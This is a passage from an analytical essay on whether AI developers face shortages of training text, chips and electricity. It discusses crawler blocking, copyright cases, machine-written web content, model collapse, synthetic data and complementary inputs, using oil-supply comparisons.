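The table compares the growth rate of training sets in the 2024 forecast, 2.4 times a year, with that of world oil output in the 1950s and 1960s, 7 percent a year. The oil figures are upper limits, and the delay approaches them when the original stock is large compared with a year's use.

| Stock multiplied by | Extra years for text, at 2.4 times a year | Extra years for oil, at 7 percent a year |
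|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | up to 10 |
| 5 | 1.8 | up to 24 |
| 25 | 3.7 | up to 48 |
| 500 | 7.1 | up to 92 |

The last two rows correspond to Ferguson and Levin's estimates. If search engines miss 96 percent of online data, the total is 25 times what they reach, and if they miss 99.8 percent, it is 500 times. Even if developers could obtain all of this data and it were as useful as the text they already have, it would sustain the old growth rate for only about four to seven more years. Mitchell Energy worked on the Barnett Shale for seventeen years before it found a cheap way to fracture the rock. Oil demand grew slowly enough for the world to wait, but a developer whose needs grow 2.4-fold a year would have little use for a source that took as long.

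The growth rate may fall, however. Villalobos and colleagues expected training sets to grow more slowly after about 2030 as computing power became harder to expand. At 50 percent a year, a 25-fold increase in the stock of text would last about eight years instead of four. Developers may also use less new text if other methods work better, and AI could keep improving without the old growth in text use. The calculation therefore shows only that new sources cannot support that growth for long.

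### A shortage without a price

A high oil price gives companies a reason to drill. Most web text has no price, so AI developers' demand for it gives writers no reason to produce more. Instead, the shortage shows up as blocked crawlers and lawsuits.

A robots.txt file is a poor substitute for a price. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement, notes that robots.txt cannot state a fee or licence, or verify a crawler's identity. More than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, so a site that blocks AI training may also disappear from search results.

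Website owners have objected to AI in particular, and have blocked some AI companies much more than others. A page's availability can therefore depend on which developer wants it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that the share of pages blocking OpenAI's crawler rose after the company announced it in 2023, while the share blocking Google's search crawler hardly changed. *Consent in Crisis* found that by April 2024, owners of the most important sources in the C4 collection had closed 26 percent of those sources' tokens to OpenAI but only 4 percent to Meta.

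Blocking also changes the mix of text available to AI developers. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), 60 percent of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler in May 2025, compared with 9 percent of misinformation sites. A developer who respects these blocks therefore loses a larger share of reputable news sites than of misinformation sites.

A website's block on AI training does not always reflect its owner's wishes. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million sites in five European countries and found that between 0.7 percent (Germany) and 3.8 percent (the Czech Republic) opted out of AI training. Default settings chosen by website platforms and hosting companies produced 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs. Where a provider blocked AI by default, 60 to 95 percent of its sites opted out, compared with at most 2.1 percent where owners had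 to switch the setting on. One platform's decision can therefore look like thousands of owners withdrawing their text. The overall opt-out rates are somewhat too low because the lists of sites came from a crawler that many blocking sites exclude.

American courts could create a price by requiring licences, but they have been slow to decide. On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had built a search tool using material derived from Thomson Reuters' legal summaries. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, the exception that permits some copying without a licence. The ruling came nineteen months after the lower court's decision. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that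 the judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI.

Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported that the main question was still open in early November. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new copyright lawsuits over AI that month. Until the courts decide, a developer cannot know whether a page it copied for free will prove expensive later.

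### The web as a commons

*Consent in Crisis* calls the open web a "data commons". Copying a web page removes nothing, whereas each boat in an open-access fishery leaves fewer fish for the others. The danger to the web is that anyone can add unlimited machine-written text at almost no cost, and later developers have to sort it from the rest.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and 2026. They used AI-detection software and corrected for its errors, which they estimated partly from pages that predate modern chatbots. By August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025.

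Machine-written text is spreading fastest on the sites that AI developers can most easily do without. On the few hundred sites most central to the web's network of links, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6 percent of pages contained it, compared with 27.5 percent on the least connected sites. Government and university sites also had less than commercial ones. The figures include human writing that AI had revised, so they overstate how much of the web is written entirely by machines.

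Some people deliberately pollute the public web text used to train AI. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that feed junk to AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which traps them in a maze of generated pages. One page of Nepenthes nonsense ended up in FineWeb, a public training dataset, after FineWeb's filter rated it as English with 98.5 percent confidence. FineWeb's filters kept only about 3 percent of such pages, so the junk is just a nuisance so far, but the example shows that a filter can accept fluent-looking text with no meaning.

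### Model collapse

The more serious worry is that models trained on other models' writing will get worse with each generation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, named this model collapse and explained how rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in a share q of all documents, and a model writes M documents for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

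(1 − q)^M

If a fact appears on average once in M documents, a set of M documents has about a 37 percent chance of omitting it. A successor model trained only on a set that omits the fact cannot learn it or pass it on.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well and wrote passages that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

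Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) replied in *Position* that the popular account of model collapse is unrealistic. They found eight different definitions of the term in 28 papers. In an earlier version of the Wikipedia experiment, the error rose and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above that of the first model, which counts as collapse under some definitions but not others. They also objected that many experiments discard all the old data after each round. Developers keep their old data, and new machine-written text accumulates alongside it.

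This difference changes the mathematics. In linear regression, the simplest case researchers have solved, replacing the data each time adds the same amount of error in every round, so after ten rounds the error is ten times as large. If data accumulate in equal batches, round i adds only 1/i² as much as the first:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The error then never exceeds 1.64 times its initial value, even as the human share of the data shrinks towards zero. Language models are far more complicated, but experiments with them have shown the same pattern.

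Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some rare content will be lost, but say it is unclear how much. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that keeping enough real data in each round of training is critical. Developers already have large collections from before 2022, which protect older knowledge well. Those collections contain nothing about later events, so subjects that are both recent and obscure are probably most at risk.

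Developers who generate text on purpose know where it came from and can control how much they use. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of ordinary and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third reworded web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary pages alone. Reworded pages alone were no faster, and newly invented textbooks alone did worse. The tests covered only one generation of models, none above 3 billion parameters, and synthetic text seemed less useful as the models grew. The results are good evidence that synthetic text can extend a supply of human writing, but not that it can replace it.

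### More text may not contain what is missing

Oil from one field can usually replace oil from another, but a trillion more tokens of product descriptions will not teach a model how a surgeon's hands move. Developers can therefore have plenty of text in total and still lack the text needed to teach a particular skill. *Consent in Crisis* found that much web text is poorly matched to what people ask chatbots to do.

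Kang and colleagues found that their models did worse on test documents when words common in those documents were rare or absent in the training data, and that no training set covered them all. Rewording a page can help a model learn the facts on it but cannot reliably supply facts the page doesn't contain.

Mathematics, programming and games are exceptions, because a computer can check a model's attempts. Each check adds information about what works, even if no person has written the answer down. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, a system that learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data, but they considered it unclear whether this would work for subjects where answers are harder to check.

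### Inputs that need one another

A manufacturer short of copper can sometimes use aluminium instead, but AI developers cannot replace missing electricity with more training text. Economists call inputs complements when more of one makes another more useful, and the scarcest complement can limit the whole process.

Suppose a company has exactly enough power for its chips. If it triples its chips every year but only doubles its power, a third of the chips will be idle after one year and more than half after two. Extra chips are worth little to that company, so their price could fall while computing is still scarce. The price of one AI input is therefore a poor measure of the shortage of computing unless one also knows which input limits the use of the others.

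Text and computing are complements too, though less strictly. Kang and colleagues fitted their results with a standard formula for a model's loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no amount of scaling can remove, and A, B, α and β are positive numbers estimated from experiments. If D is fixed, adding parameters shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Better results are still possible for a while, but the loss can never fall below B/D^β + E.

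Developers can partly escape these limits by substituting one input for another. They can use computing power to generate training text, or buy more efficient chips to save electricity. But generating text takes chips and power that other work also needs, so it may only shift the shortage from data to chips and power. Forecasts that compare several inputs, as Epoch AI's did in 2024, are more useful than those that project the supply of only one.

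### Does AI shorten its own response lag?

AI might speed up the search for substitutes for its own inputs, and has already done so for text, whereas oil helped the invention of hydraulic fracturing only by funding it. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, which is about 36.5 trillion a year, or half the output of the 10 million hypothetical typists. Most of that was ordinary conversation with users, but a developer with a suitable model can also produce useful rewordings of existing text. Kang and colleagues found that a model of about 8 billion parameters wrote training text as well as larger ones did, so developers do not need the most advanced systems for this.

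AI can also help write software that gets more work out of existing chips. Capacity for running AI agents grew much faster than computing power in the year to November 2026, although nobody has separated AI's contribution from that of human engineers. Research into more efficient software also needs chips for its experiments.

In electricity, by contrast, the waits for large transformers grew longer between 2024 and 2026 even as AI models improved greatly, partly because AI companies were ordering transformers too. A model can help design a substation or fill in an application, but that does not give a factory more space or persuade residents to accept a data centre. So far, AI has shortened the lag mainly where the remedy is software, as the last column of the table shows.

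| Input | Ownership | Price | Substitutes | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Many writers, publishers and platforms, whose rights over training are in dispute | None for most web text; negotiated fees for some archives | Repeated passes, rewordings, problems with checkable answers, private data | Short for synthetic text; years for lawsuits and for digitising large archives |
| Chips | A few manufacturers, then whoever buys the chips | Clear sale and rental prices, though export controls keep some buyers out | More efficient software, smaller models, less advanced chips | Months to convert production lines; years to build factories |
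| Power | Utilities, generating companies and data centres with their own plants | Clear, but often regulated, and a higher payment may not secure an earlier grid connection | More efficient chips, on-site generation, batteries, running less at peak hours | Fairly short for batteries; five years or more for large turbines and transformers |
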